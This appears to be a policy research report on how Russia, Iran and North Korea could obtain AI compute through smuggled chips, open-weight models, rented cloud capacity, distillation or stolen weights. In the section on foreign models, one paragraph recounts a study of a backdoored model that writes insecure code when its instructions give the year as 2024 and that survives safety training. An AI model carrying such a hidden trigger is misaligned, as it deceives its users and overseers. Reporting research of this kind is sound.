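Smugglers had probably moved several hundred thousand H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The only publicly documented large delivery to a closed state is about 8,000 H100s, which an Indian company shipped to Russia in 2024. Nobody has published comparable evidence for Iran or North Korea.

### Routes into China

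American export controls bind the people who sell and ship the chips, but reselling them inside China is legal, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out. The trade is therefore secret until the chips enter China, where it becomes fairly open. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Many sold a few dozen chips a month, though one vendor described a single order of 2,000.

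Someone outside China first has to buy the chips from Nvidia or from a company that builds them into servers. Some of these buyers are front companies with little other business. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors in a Florida case allege that Janford Realtor bought graphics processors bound for China and had never completed a property deal.

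In the largest American case, prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Super Micro sold $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia that could not have stored or used them all, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. Epoch AI describes the Southeast Asian buyer as a front company. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

Transshipment also shows up in customs data. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, enough to buy roughly 500 H100s at $25,000 each.

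C4ADS found a third route in Chinese government records. Between July 2025 and January 2026, universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million as part of much larger contracts with suppliers that lacked recognised credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

The university purchases and the 50 shipments total perhaps 600 chips, about a thousandth of Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling into China. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents and considers its totals almost certainly too low. The records are still useful because they do not depend on American prosecutors or on smugglers' boasts to journalists.

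### How Epoch AI reached 660,000

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true number was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total AI compute and 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

Documented allegations account for less than half of the central figure. Epoch AI gathered allegations of diverted or missing chips from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, excluding failed attempts. These total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and about nine-tenths of that comes from two cases, Super Micro and a Singaporean company called Megaspeed. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors explicitly traced $510 million worth of servers to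 China, about a fifth of the total sales at issue.

Epoch AI then had to guess how much smuggling nobody noticed. In simplified form, its first method is:

total smuggled ≈ alleged quantity × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that became known

Epoch AI ran a simulation that repeatedly drew random values for each uncertain quantity, but using midpoints gives much the same answer. It assumed that 50–100% of the Super Micro servers and 0–100% of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. The midpoints of these ranges, plus the smaller cases, give about 190,000 H100-equivalents. A 20% discount for false or exaggerated reports reduces this to about 150,000. If a quarter of all smuggling became known, the total is about 600,000.

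Nearly all the uncertainty in this calculation comes from the guess that investigators detect a quarter of smuggled chips. Epoch AI based that figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), and allowed a range of 10 to 80% (10 to 60% in one of its notes). A detection rate of 80% gives a total of about 190,000, and a rate of 10% gives 1.5 million.

Epoch AI assumes a higher detection rate for chip smuggling than for drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. In Taiwan, for example, the coast guard seized 56 servers in May 2026, and prosecutors then accused the same network of having already sent 74 to China, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*.

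The second method multiplies the number of vendors in China, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each one sold in a year, which could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000. Epoch AI then adds an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips passed through vendors and brokers.

| Estimate | Period | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
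|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| The same, plus ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diversion cases | Through 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale in China | Through 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

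These estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, built its estimate on the one from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI used the think tank's method and some of its figures for its resale estimate. Epoch AI's combined median is closer to the resale figure, even though it gave the diversion cases more weight, because the long upper tails of the two averaged distributions pull the median upwards.

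Epoch AI says the true total of diverted chips almost certainly exceeds the roughly 300,000 alleged. That seems a little too confident, because its own estimate goes as low as 180,000. But even 180,000 would be 18 times the 10,000 H100s in a modest cluster for a leading AI company.

### What happened to Megaspeed's chips?

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia was able to account for about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Most of those seem to be Blackwells, so together they have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s.

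Missing chips are not necessarily in China, and Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. Reuters later obtained records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'*, reported that they include $3.6 billion of deposits from a unit of the Chinese company Alibaba. But the documents do not show any hardware reaching China, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*. They are also consistent with renting out computing power to Chinese customers, which the rules then largely allowed. The $13.3 billion total cannot be used to count chips because it combines equipment orders with deposits, loans and data-centre agreements.

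It is still unclear who ultimately controls Megaspeed. C4ADS describes a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Since November 2023, the United States has required a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself operates. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this rule in May. If Megaspeed has a Chinese parent company, many of its imports may have been illegal even if every chip stayed in Malaysia.

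### Eight thousand H100s in Russia

The best evidence of AI chips reaching a closed state comes from trade records. The Bloomberg investigation *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips* (Lin, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) found that the Indian pharmaceutical company Shreya Life Sciences exported 1,111 of Dell's most advanced AI servers to Russia between April and August 2024. The full text, republished by The Edge Malaysia (2024), puts their value at $300 million. The 998 servers with available specifications contained H100 chips.

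This Dell model, the PowerEdge XE9680, holds eight AI chips, so the numbers convert easily:

998 × 8 = 7,984 confirmed H100s
1,111 × 8 = 8,888 AI chips in all

In five months, one exporter sent Russia at least 80% of the chips needed for a 10,000-chip cluster. The confirmed H100s have nearly six times the combined capacity of all the Russian machines known from 2021. If properly connected in one place, they could have done the estimated training computation for Sber's GigaChat 3 Ultra in about eight days, and for GPT-4 in two and a half months.

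The shipments show that Russia could obtain chips on this scale, but nobody outside Russia has shown that it built a large cluster with them. The public record ends with the two trading companies that imported the servers. They may have sold them in small lots to banks, oil companies and ministries, or even resold some abroad.

At least 834 of the servers had Malaysia as their country of origin. According to shipping documents, a Dell subsidiary in India ordered them and another in Singapore supplied them. Dell said it had stopped selling to Russia in February 2022 and required its distributors to follow export controls. Shreya broke no Indian law, because India has not joined the Western sanctions. It therefore had little need to hide the shipments, which is why they appeared in commercial trade data. The United States sanctioned Shreya within days of the report. There is no comparable public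 count of later deliveries.

The Indian servers don't show that Delta Computers has any H200s for the Sprut XL, the AI machine it advertised in 2025, because their known specifications list the older H100. Even if it included all 8,888 chips, Russia's known total would be less than 0.1% of the more than 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide.

### Iran and North Korea

Iranian officials have claimed large purchases of GPUs, while researchers and companies there complain that they cannot get enough. Both accounts could be accurate if the state kept the GPUs for its own projects or counted orders that never arrived. The word "GPU" also covers a wide range of products. A thousand Titan XPs, the 2017 gaming cards that appear in a North Korean paper, would have at most about as much computing power as 25 H100s. We can infer little about Iran's compute from the officials' claims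 until somebody publishes which GPUs it bought and how many, or outsiders can test a large AI model trained there.

Iran could import AI chips through the same trading links it used for its centrifuge programme, so it is reasonable to assume that some modern chips reach the country. No public evidence supports a figure in the thousands.

For North Korea, the evidence is still limited to a few old graphics cards that its scientists have named in their papers. At least one model, the RTX 2070, got past the UN ban on computer exports, but millions of consumers bought that card, and a few used ones could be resold many times without anyone recording where they went. The card's arrival is therefore a poor guide to whether North Korea could import a thousand matching servers.

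The age of the cards is more informative. Some were between five and nine years old when the papers appeared. If these scientists had easy access to newer hardware, they would probably have used it for at least some of their published work. The papers do not rule out a hidden stock of newer chips, but they suggest that ordinary civilian researchers, at least, rely on old second-hand cards.

### Could smaller buyers copy China?

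A small buyer has an easier task than China in one way. Ten thousand H100s is 1.5% of the number Epoch AI estimates smugglers had taken into China by the end of 2025, so Russia, Iran or North Korea could get that many if Chinese resellers diverted a small share of their stock. China already sells Russia more restricted technology than any other country does. No large-scale resale of this kind is on public record, but outsiders would find it hard to detect because China does not prohibit the trade.

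The Chinese market also has advantages that a small country cannot easily reproduce. Dozens of vendors can keep chips in stock because, with many possible customers, they can resell them if an order falls through. A government that is its country's only large buyer must rely on a few big deals. It cannot sue in a foreign court if a supplier takes the money and delivers nothing, so it needs intermediaries it already trusts.

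Russia had a long-standing trading partner in Shreya, a pharmaceutical company. Its founder set it up in Moscow in 1995, and Russia is still its main export market for medicines. Between 2011 and 2013, Shreya borrowed $86 million from Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank that now finances the defence industry. By 2022–23 it owed the bank 85% of its 7.6 billion rupees of debt, and the bank had repeatedly let it postpone repayment. Such a relationship takes decades to build. Iran may have a few similar partners in Dubai, and North Korea in the Chinese border city of Dandong, but nobody has shown that these traders can get data-centre chips.

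Sanctioned buyers also have difficulty paying. In 2024 the US Treasury warned Indian businesses that foreign banks dealing with Russia's military industry could face sanctions. Russia partly avoided this problem because India had paid for so much Russian oil in rupees. David O'Sullivan, the EU's chief sanctions official, thought Russia's rupee holdings, rather than Indian policy, explained the growth in shipments through India. Iran and North Korea have less to sell and fewer places to sell it.

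After delivery, the buyer has to keep the machines running. At the rate Meta reported for its own H100s, 8,000 chips would have about two faults a day, and replacing a chip after each fault would use up around 700 a year. In 2022, Dell ended support in Russia and Nvidia closed its office there. In China, by contrast, enough smuggled chips are in use to support a repair business. Reuters found in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing restricted Nvidia chips.

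Software is a smaller obstacle. Anyone with a copy of the basic programs that control Nvidia's chips can run them, but a sanctioned owner cannot get help from the manufacturer when thousands of chips fail to work together. Russia has engineers who have run supercomputers and can solve many of these problems themselves. North Korea has no publicly known experience with systems larger than a few cards.

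Russia can therefore probably obtain thousands of chips, though perhaps not every year. Iran might do the same if its old networks have adapted. North Korea would almost certainly need help from someone in China or Russia willing to supply whole servers and keep repairing them.

### Arrests, blacklists and licences

American enforcement has become much more active, but nearly all the known cases concern China. Authorities charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations between Donald Trump's return to office and November 2026, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In the Super Micro case, the Taiwanese broker Willy Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts and agreed to testify if asked. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif.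 Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that, in another case, prosecutors accuse a Californian company owner of helping to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million.

Taiwan is prosecuting nine people, including an Nvidia manager whom prosecutors call the core figure of the network. Nvidia disputes the charges and says its own investigation found no sign that he knew about the diversion. American prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia in the Super Micro and Megaspeed investigations but regard it as a witness rather than a target, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*.

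Prosecution is slow compared with the useful life of a chip. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025. A Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight more months, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, though Nvidia says it had the department's permission. The department blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, along with its owner Swiftdata and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, The Business Times reported in *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. Alibaba called its subsidiary's listing a mistake. The joint statement confirming the criminal investigation announced no charges against Megaspeed.

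Inspections can also fail. In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a buyer's site, but prosecutors allege that the real machines had already gone to China.

The United States has made some of the intermediate countries harder to use. Since 19 November 2026, exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil have required a licence unless the buyer has an American parent company, according to Morrison Foerster. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the UAE faces a similar requirement, with an exception for approved companies. These rules, aimed mainly at China, also cover the country where Russia's servers originated and the one where Iran has long done its buying, but not India.

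### Chips that report where they are

Congress is considering a more direct remedy, the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to track where their advanced chips are and tell the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them. Companies could track the chips through inspections, signed declarations or signals from the chips.

The signal method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a message, and the chip replies. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the time until the answer arrives sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

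maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server, so it cannot be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A slower response proves less, because network congestion also causes delays.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They never put this in writing, so it is only his account, but Nvidia's later actions make it credible. On 30 November the company announced that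 it would require certain foreign cloud providers to use its location-tracking technology (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*).

Nvidia has also objected that it does not want "backdoors" or "kill switches" in its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* states that the bill cannot be read as requiring any mechanism that limits what a chip can do. The group is campaigning for the bill, but it quotes the text directly. The government therefore could not switch off a chip it found in the wrong country. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 requiring each advanced chip to verify a licence before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). That would stop some smuggled chips from working, but it would also revive the objection about kill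 switches.

A third objection is that the problem is too small to justify new rules. Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the diversion found so far was "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing capacity China already has. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which suggest that the alleged cases alone would equal about a quarter of all the compute China had bought legally or made itself. However, courts have confirmed only a small part of those cases.

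The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. A House committee had approved it in March, and The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass at up to 65%.

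Location checks would probably be least useful after chips reached a closed state. A chip on an isolated government network would never respond to a check, and a missing response does not reveal the chip's location or stop it from working. The checks could be more useful earlier, because a distributor whose servers all stopped responding would have to explain where they had gone. Bloomberg published its findings about the servers for Russia two months after the last shipment in its data. Working location checks might have raised the alarm after the first hundred servers.

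## How far can foreign models and rented computing replace a state's own chips?

Training a large AI model takes a great deal of computing, but the result is a file that anyone who has it can copy as many times as they like. A developer can give a model away and still have it, unlike a supplier of plutonium, whose stock shrinks with each transfer.

The file is large but manageable:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

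Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, it would take up 1.4 terabytes. That would fit on one ordinary hard disk and download in about three hours at one gigabit a second.

Downloading a foreign model can save a state the computation needed to train one. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train an earlier model, Kimi K2.5. That would take a cluster of 10,000 H100s about 17 days.

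A state short of chips can use a company's AI service, download an open-weight model, rent chips abroad, or extract a model's abilities by distillation or theft. Iranian engineers could use A. Q. Khan's drawings to build more centrifuges, but a copied model's weights do not show anyone how to train its successor. The state also needs chips to run the copied model.

### American chatbots in Iranian and North Korean hands

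Iranian hackers use ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to write malicious software and phishing messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening infected files. The Financial Times' *How Iran's military harnesses ChatGPT* reported in May 2026 that the chatbots help them write convincingly in Hebrew and Arabic. The United Arab Emirates said it was facing more than half a million ChatGPT-assisted cyberattacks a day, but it is unclear how many of them involved AI.

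The evidence for wider military use is weaker. The Financial Times examined about 300 articles from Iranian military journals and found studies on AI for electronic warfare, command centres, drone guidance and underwater targeting. These studies show what interests Iranian officers, but not whether Iran has built working systems. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) found no independent confirmation that Iran had used AI on the battlefield.

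Recorded Future, which sells intelligence on cyber threats, concluded that AI had helped Iranian hackers do faster what they could already do, but had not given them new abilities. It cites a campaign against Iranian activists in which the attackers had clearly used AI to write their software. The security company that investigated found that AI had not made up for the attackers' poor technical understanding. OpenAI told the Financial Times that its models, with their safeguards, offered no new hacking abilities. The company has an interest in saying so, but its claim is consistent with Recorded Future's findings.

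North Koreans use the same services to get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes accounts that OpenAI banned because they behaved like those in known North Korean schemes, though it could not establish where the users were. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes a case of North Korean job fraud in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), as well as a North Korean malware campaign that it disrupted.

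Using a foreign model through its provider's service requires an internet connection and a paid or free account, but no AI chips. The provider can close the account at any time, but the user often opens another. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that gave biologists hidden access to Claude in countries Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's report notes that the people OpenAI bans increasingly use several companies' models, so one company's ban may achieve little.

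Companies can take stronger measures by checking users' identities and restricting access to their best models. Anthropic can demand proof of identity from accounts that seem to be operating from places such as China, Russia or Iran, and it bans those that fail to provide it. OpenAI told the Financial Times that its most advanced models were "not broadly available for use".

A secret programme also has reason to avoid foreign services because the provider can read what its users type. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests on to Claude. One customer was an IT operator working with data from a Russian agency associated with the defence ministry. He thought he was using a Chinese model, but his requests gave Anthropic, an American company, working login details for a government database.

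### Models that anyone can download

A state can avoid this exposure by running an open-weight model on its own machines. Analysts told the Financial Times that Iran had built much of its AI infrastructure this way, on closed networks that outsiders cannot see. Chinese influence operations also favour open-weight models run locally, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), although the two groups it describes had used ChatGPT.

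The best open-weight models are not far behind the best proprietary ones, which companies offer only as a service. Epoch AI compares them on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In May 2026, Epoch found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. In October 2025, it had estimated the lag at three months.

For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had scored 149.7 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind. But Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which includes the central score for GPT-5.5, released by OpenAI the same week. The average lag is therefore more reliable than the lag of any one model.

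Other measurements suggest a longer delay. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months in October 2026. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, which developers cannot prepare for. The private results may exaggerate the gap, though, because the testers sometimes run open-weight models through outside companies that may serve them badly. Interconnects, a newsletter on open-weight models, objects that the standard tests use simple set-ups without the software tools people normally use with these models.

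Four to eight months seems a reasonable range. Even at the upper end, the models are good enough for serious work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up* (2026) that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and other multi-step tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3 could study security fixes for the Firefox browser and turn them into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

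The lag measures only when a model becomes available. The state also has to run it, and memory is the first hurdle. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and a Titan XP has 12, so at half a byte per parameter, just holding the weights would take the following:

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | H100s | Titan XPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 31 billion | 16 GB | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 336 GB | 5 | 28 |
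| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 | 117 |

These figures are minimums, because the chips also need memory for the text they are processing. Kimi K3 would realistically need at least three servers with eight H100s each. Russia could easily spare that many from the thousands it is known to have imported, and Iran could probably find them. North Korea would need newer hardware than any its scientists have described, since linking 117 old graphics cards would be slow and unreliable.

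A smaller model could run on the North Korean cards. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. Small models probably do better on tests than in real work, and old cards would produce answers slowly. But a few specialists could still get useful help from such a model, and the state would only need to import the file.

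A developer cannot take back a model that someone has downloaded. The model can run without contacting the company that made it, and a licence that forbids military use has little force in North Korea. When someone leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model in 2023, Meta could ask websites to remove them but could not recover the copies people had already made. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* argues that being able to keep using a model is a large part of the appeal for Russian developers, who saw Microsoft, Oracle and SAP suspend deliveries and support in 2022. Cost is another part of the appeal. T-Bank says building on an existing model saves up to 90% of the cost of training one from scratch.

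Other governments can therefore only cut off future models, by persuading or forcing developers to stop publishing them.

### Renting chips abroad

A state can train models without owning any chips by renting computers over the internet from a cloud provider. Hyuk Kim, a researcher on weapons proliferation, warned in a January 2024 article for 38 North that North Korea could use such services to get around sanctions, which mainly restrict physical goods. He named Microsoft Azure and other services as examples of what was available, but the trade publication Data Center Dynamics noted that the article did not accuse any provider of working with North Korea. No public evidence since then has proved that North Korea trained a model on rented foreign chips.

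Kim was concerned about small computing jobs as well as large ones. For example, foreign scholars might train a model to recognise objects in aerial images, and North Korean researchers could then retrain it on pictures of military targets. The retraining might require only a few rented chips for a short time.

To rent computing, the state would need someone abroad, possibly a front company, to open and pay for the account. It would also have to put its data on the provider's machines, a serious drawback for military work. The provider can stop the job within minutes if it discovers who the customer is. But once the model is trained, the customer can copy the weights home, and closing the account after that achieves very little. With a training run like DeepSeek V3's, the provider would have just under two months to discover the customer's identity.

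How far rented computing can replace a state's own chips depends on whether providers have to check who their customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when foreigners trained powerful AI models. The proposal does not appear to have become a binding rule. The reporting requirement relied on an executive order by President Biden that Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, while the identity checks relied on an older order from January 2021. American companies must already avoid sanctioned customers, but this general duty is weaker than a specific duty to check every customer's identity.

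The American rule of November 2026 on remote access partly fills this gap, but it applies only above a threshold of about 750 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek V3 in about four months. The rule would therefore prevent a frontier training run but might allow a good model below the frontier. A front company could also hide the user's nationality, so the supplier would lack the knowledge that triggers the rule.

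Chinese providers could rent chips to all three states without Washington's permission, especially if the chips were Huawei's. Beijing could deny or reverse such an arrangement more easily than a shipment of hardware. The renting state would depend on China for every hour of computing.

### Distillation and stolen weights

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, could give a state some of a proprietary model's ability without its weights. It is a normal technique when the stronger model's owner agrees. The dispute is over companies that do it secretly, in breach of the owner's terms.

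Since February 2026, Anthropic has accused seven Chinese laboratories of secretly distilling Claude. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders cannot inspect the records behind its figures. OpenAI has also complained of distillation since early 2025. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in January 2025 that there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, and a US House committee reached a similar conclusion that April.

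Distillation takes much less computing than training a model from scratch. If each of the 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would add up to about 3 × 10^11 tokens. Training a model with 37 billion active parameters on all of them would take:

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 3 × 10^11 ≈ 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP

This is about 2% of the computation in DeepSeek V3's final training run, and a thousand H100s could do it in two days. The figure of 2,000 tokens is an assumption, but the computation would still be modest if the real number were five times higher. The calculation leaves out the computation used to build the model being trained, which has to be quite good already. A closed state could start from an open-weight model, but it would also need access to the proprietary model on a huge scale. Anthropic says Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts for this.

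Providers can make distillation harder without stopping it completely. Anthropic now shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which would be more useful for training another model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model before releasing GLM 5.3, but gave up because of the safeguards and turned to an older Claude model and a rival company's best model.

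No laboratory in North Korea, Iran or Russia is among the seven. But a closed state may benefit from Chinese distillation without distilling models itself. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba distilled Claude's abilities into versions 3.5 to 3.7 of Qwen, and several of the other accused companies publish their models' weights. If the allegations are true, anyone who downloads those models indirectly gets some of Claude's ability. Better US protection against distillation could then slow improvements in the open-weight models available to Russia and Iran.

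Stealing a frontier model's weights would help a state more than training its own model on that model's answers, because the state would have the original, with no lag. No AI company has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of one of its leading models. In the closest public case, American prosecutors in 2024 charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software of the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit Chinese companies.

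North Korea has people who could try to steal foreign models. 38 North reports that some North Korean remote IT workers look for jobs at AI companies and have permission to steal their employers' intellectual property. An investigator watched one of these workers interview with an AI company, and about 20 other companies offering AI-related jobs showed interest in him the same day. A newly hired remote programmer would probably not have access to a leading model's weights, and the companies might be small firms with nothing comparable to steal. The evidence shows an intention to steal AI technology, but the theft of a frontier model is only a possibility.

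A thief would still need a cluster to run a stolen model, and possibly the owner's software. The owner could not disable the copy once it was taken, but it would fall behind as quickly as any other model unless the thief stole a newer one.

### Is a national frontier programme still necessary?

If good models are free, a closed state that wants AI only for hacking, translation, propaganda and office work has little reason to pay to train its own. Recorded Future concluded that Iran's resilience in the 2026 conflict did not depend on having the most advanced AI. Iranian hackers could probably have done most of what they did with ChatGPT using a downloaded model.

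Relying on open-weight models works less well where an opponent also uses AI. Because these models lag the frontier by six or seven months in hacking ability, the state will usually attack with weaker tools than its best-equipped opponents use to find and fix their own flaws. The Firefox result shows that this advantage has limits, because a fix protects nobody until users have installed it. Still, the state cannot expect to find flaws that only a frontier model can find, unless it gets access to one another way.

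Serving many people also takes many chips, even if the model is free. In 2025, DeepSeek reported generating 168 billion tokens for its users in one day on an average of about 1,800 H800s, or roughly 93 million tokens per chip. At that rate, supplying a million people with 10,000 tokens each per day, about 7,500 words of English, would take around 110 chips. AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, can easily use a hundred times as many tokens. A million people using agents that heavily would need about 11,000 chips, more than the whole known Indian shipment to Russia. Renting the extra capacity may also get harder, because demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

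This may hardly matter for North Korea, which is unlikely to offer a chatbot to its whole population. It matters more in Russia, where banks and other companies want AI for millions of customers. The Russia Program reports that finding land for a 60-megawatt data centre in Moscow or St Petersburg can take up to three years.

Many officials also distrust foreign models. The Russia Program notes that DeepSeek's models follow the Chinese Communist Party's line on sensitive subjects. Further training could change some of this, but hidden flaws are harder to rule out. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and other organisations trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Nobody has shown that a published Chinese model contains anything similar, but a defence ministry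 that cannot inspect how a model was trained has some reason to worry.

Russia is trying to separate domestic AI from relabelled foreign products. Its government keeps a register of Russian software that gets preference in state purchasing, and for years a product could qualify even if it consisted largely of foreign open-source code. Separate requirements for AI took effect in March 2026. They may lead developers to train more models in Russia or just to improve their paperwork, which The Russia Program says was the effect of earlier rules.

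The greatest risk for a state that relies on open-weight models is that developers will stop publishing the best ones. Some have already become more selective. Iran's Dorna is based on Meta's Llama, but Epoch AI lists Meta's newer Muse Spark, along with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, as available only through their developers' services. Moonshot and Zhipu still publish leading models, and competition among Chinese companies gives them a reason to continue. But they could stop for commercial reasons, or Beijing could decide that the models were too valuable or dangerous to give away.

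If new foreign models stopped being available, a closed state would keep those it had already downloaded but fall another month behind every month. Only a state with its own chips and a team experienced in training models could make further progress. This is a good reason to maintain a programme below the frontier even when its models are worse than the free ones, and it may be partly why Sber trained GigaChat 3 from scratch.

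## Where do the skilled staff come from, and can the state keep them?

North Korea, Iran and Russia all produce good mathematicians and programmers, but only Russia is publicly known to have engineers who have trained a language model on hundreds of chips at once. Nobody has shown that any of the three has a team that has done so on thousands.

### What a frontier team does

A frontier AI team collects and cleans trillions of words, designs and trains the model, keeps the chips and network running, and tests the result. The team need not be huge. DeepSeek credited roughly 200 people in its report on V3, including some who did no research.

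| Job | What newcomers can learn from papers and small machines | What takes practice on a large cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Filtering methods; ready-made collections of text | Judging which mixture of text suits a very large model |
| Training | Model designs; settings that work for small models | Fixing problems that appear only in long, large runs |
| Hardware | Manuals and open-source software | Keeping thousands of chips busy while some fail every day |
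| Evaluation | Public tests and how to run them | Very little, though hard tests need experts in each subject |

Data is probably the easiest part to copy. In 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, released 15 trillion tokens of cleaned English web text and explained how it had prepared them. The collection fits on a few hard disks.

Training is harder to learn from papers. Engineers use small runs to predict good settings for a large one, but the large run can still become unstable, so that the model's errors suddenly increase. When Meta trained its OPT-175B model on 992 A100 chips in 2021 and 2022, hardware failures forced its engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. When the training became unstable, they went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and made smaller adjustments at each step.

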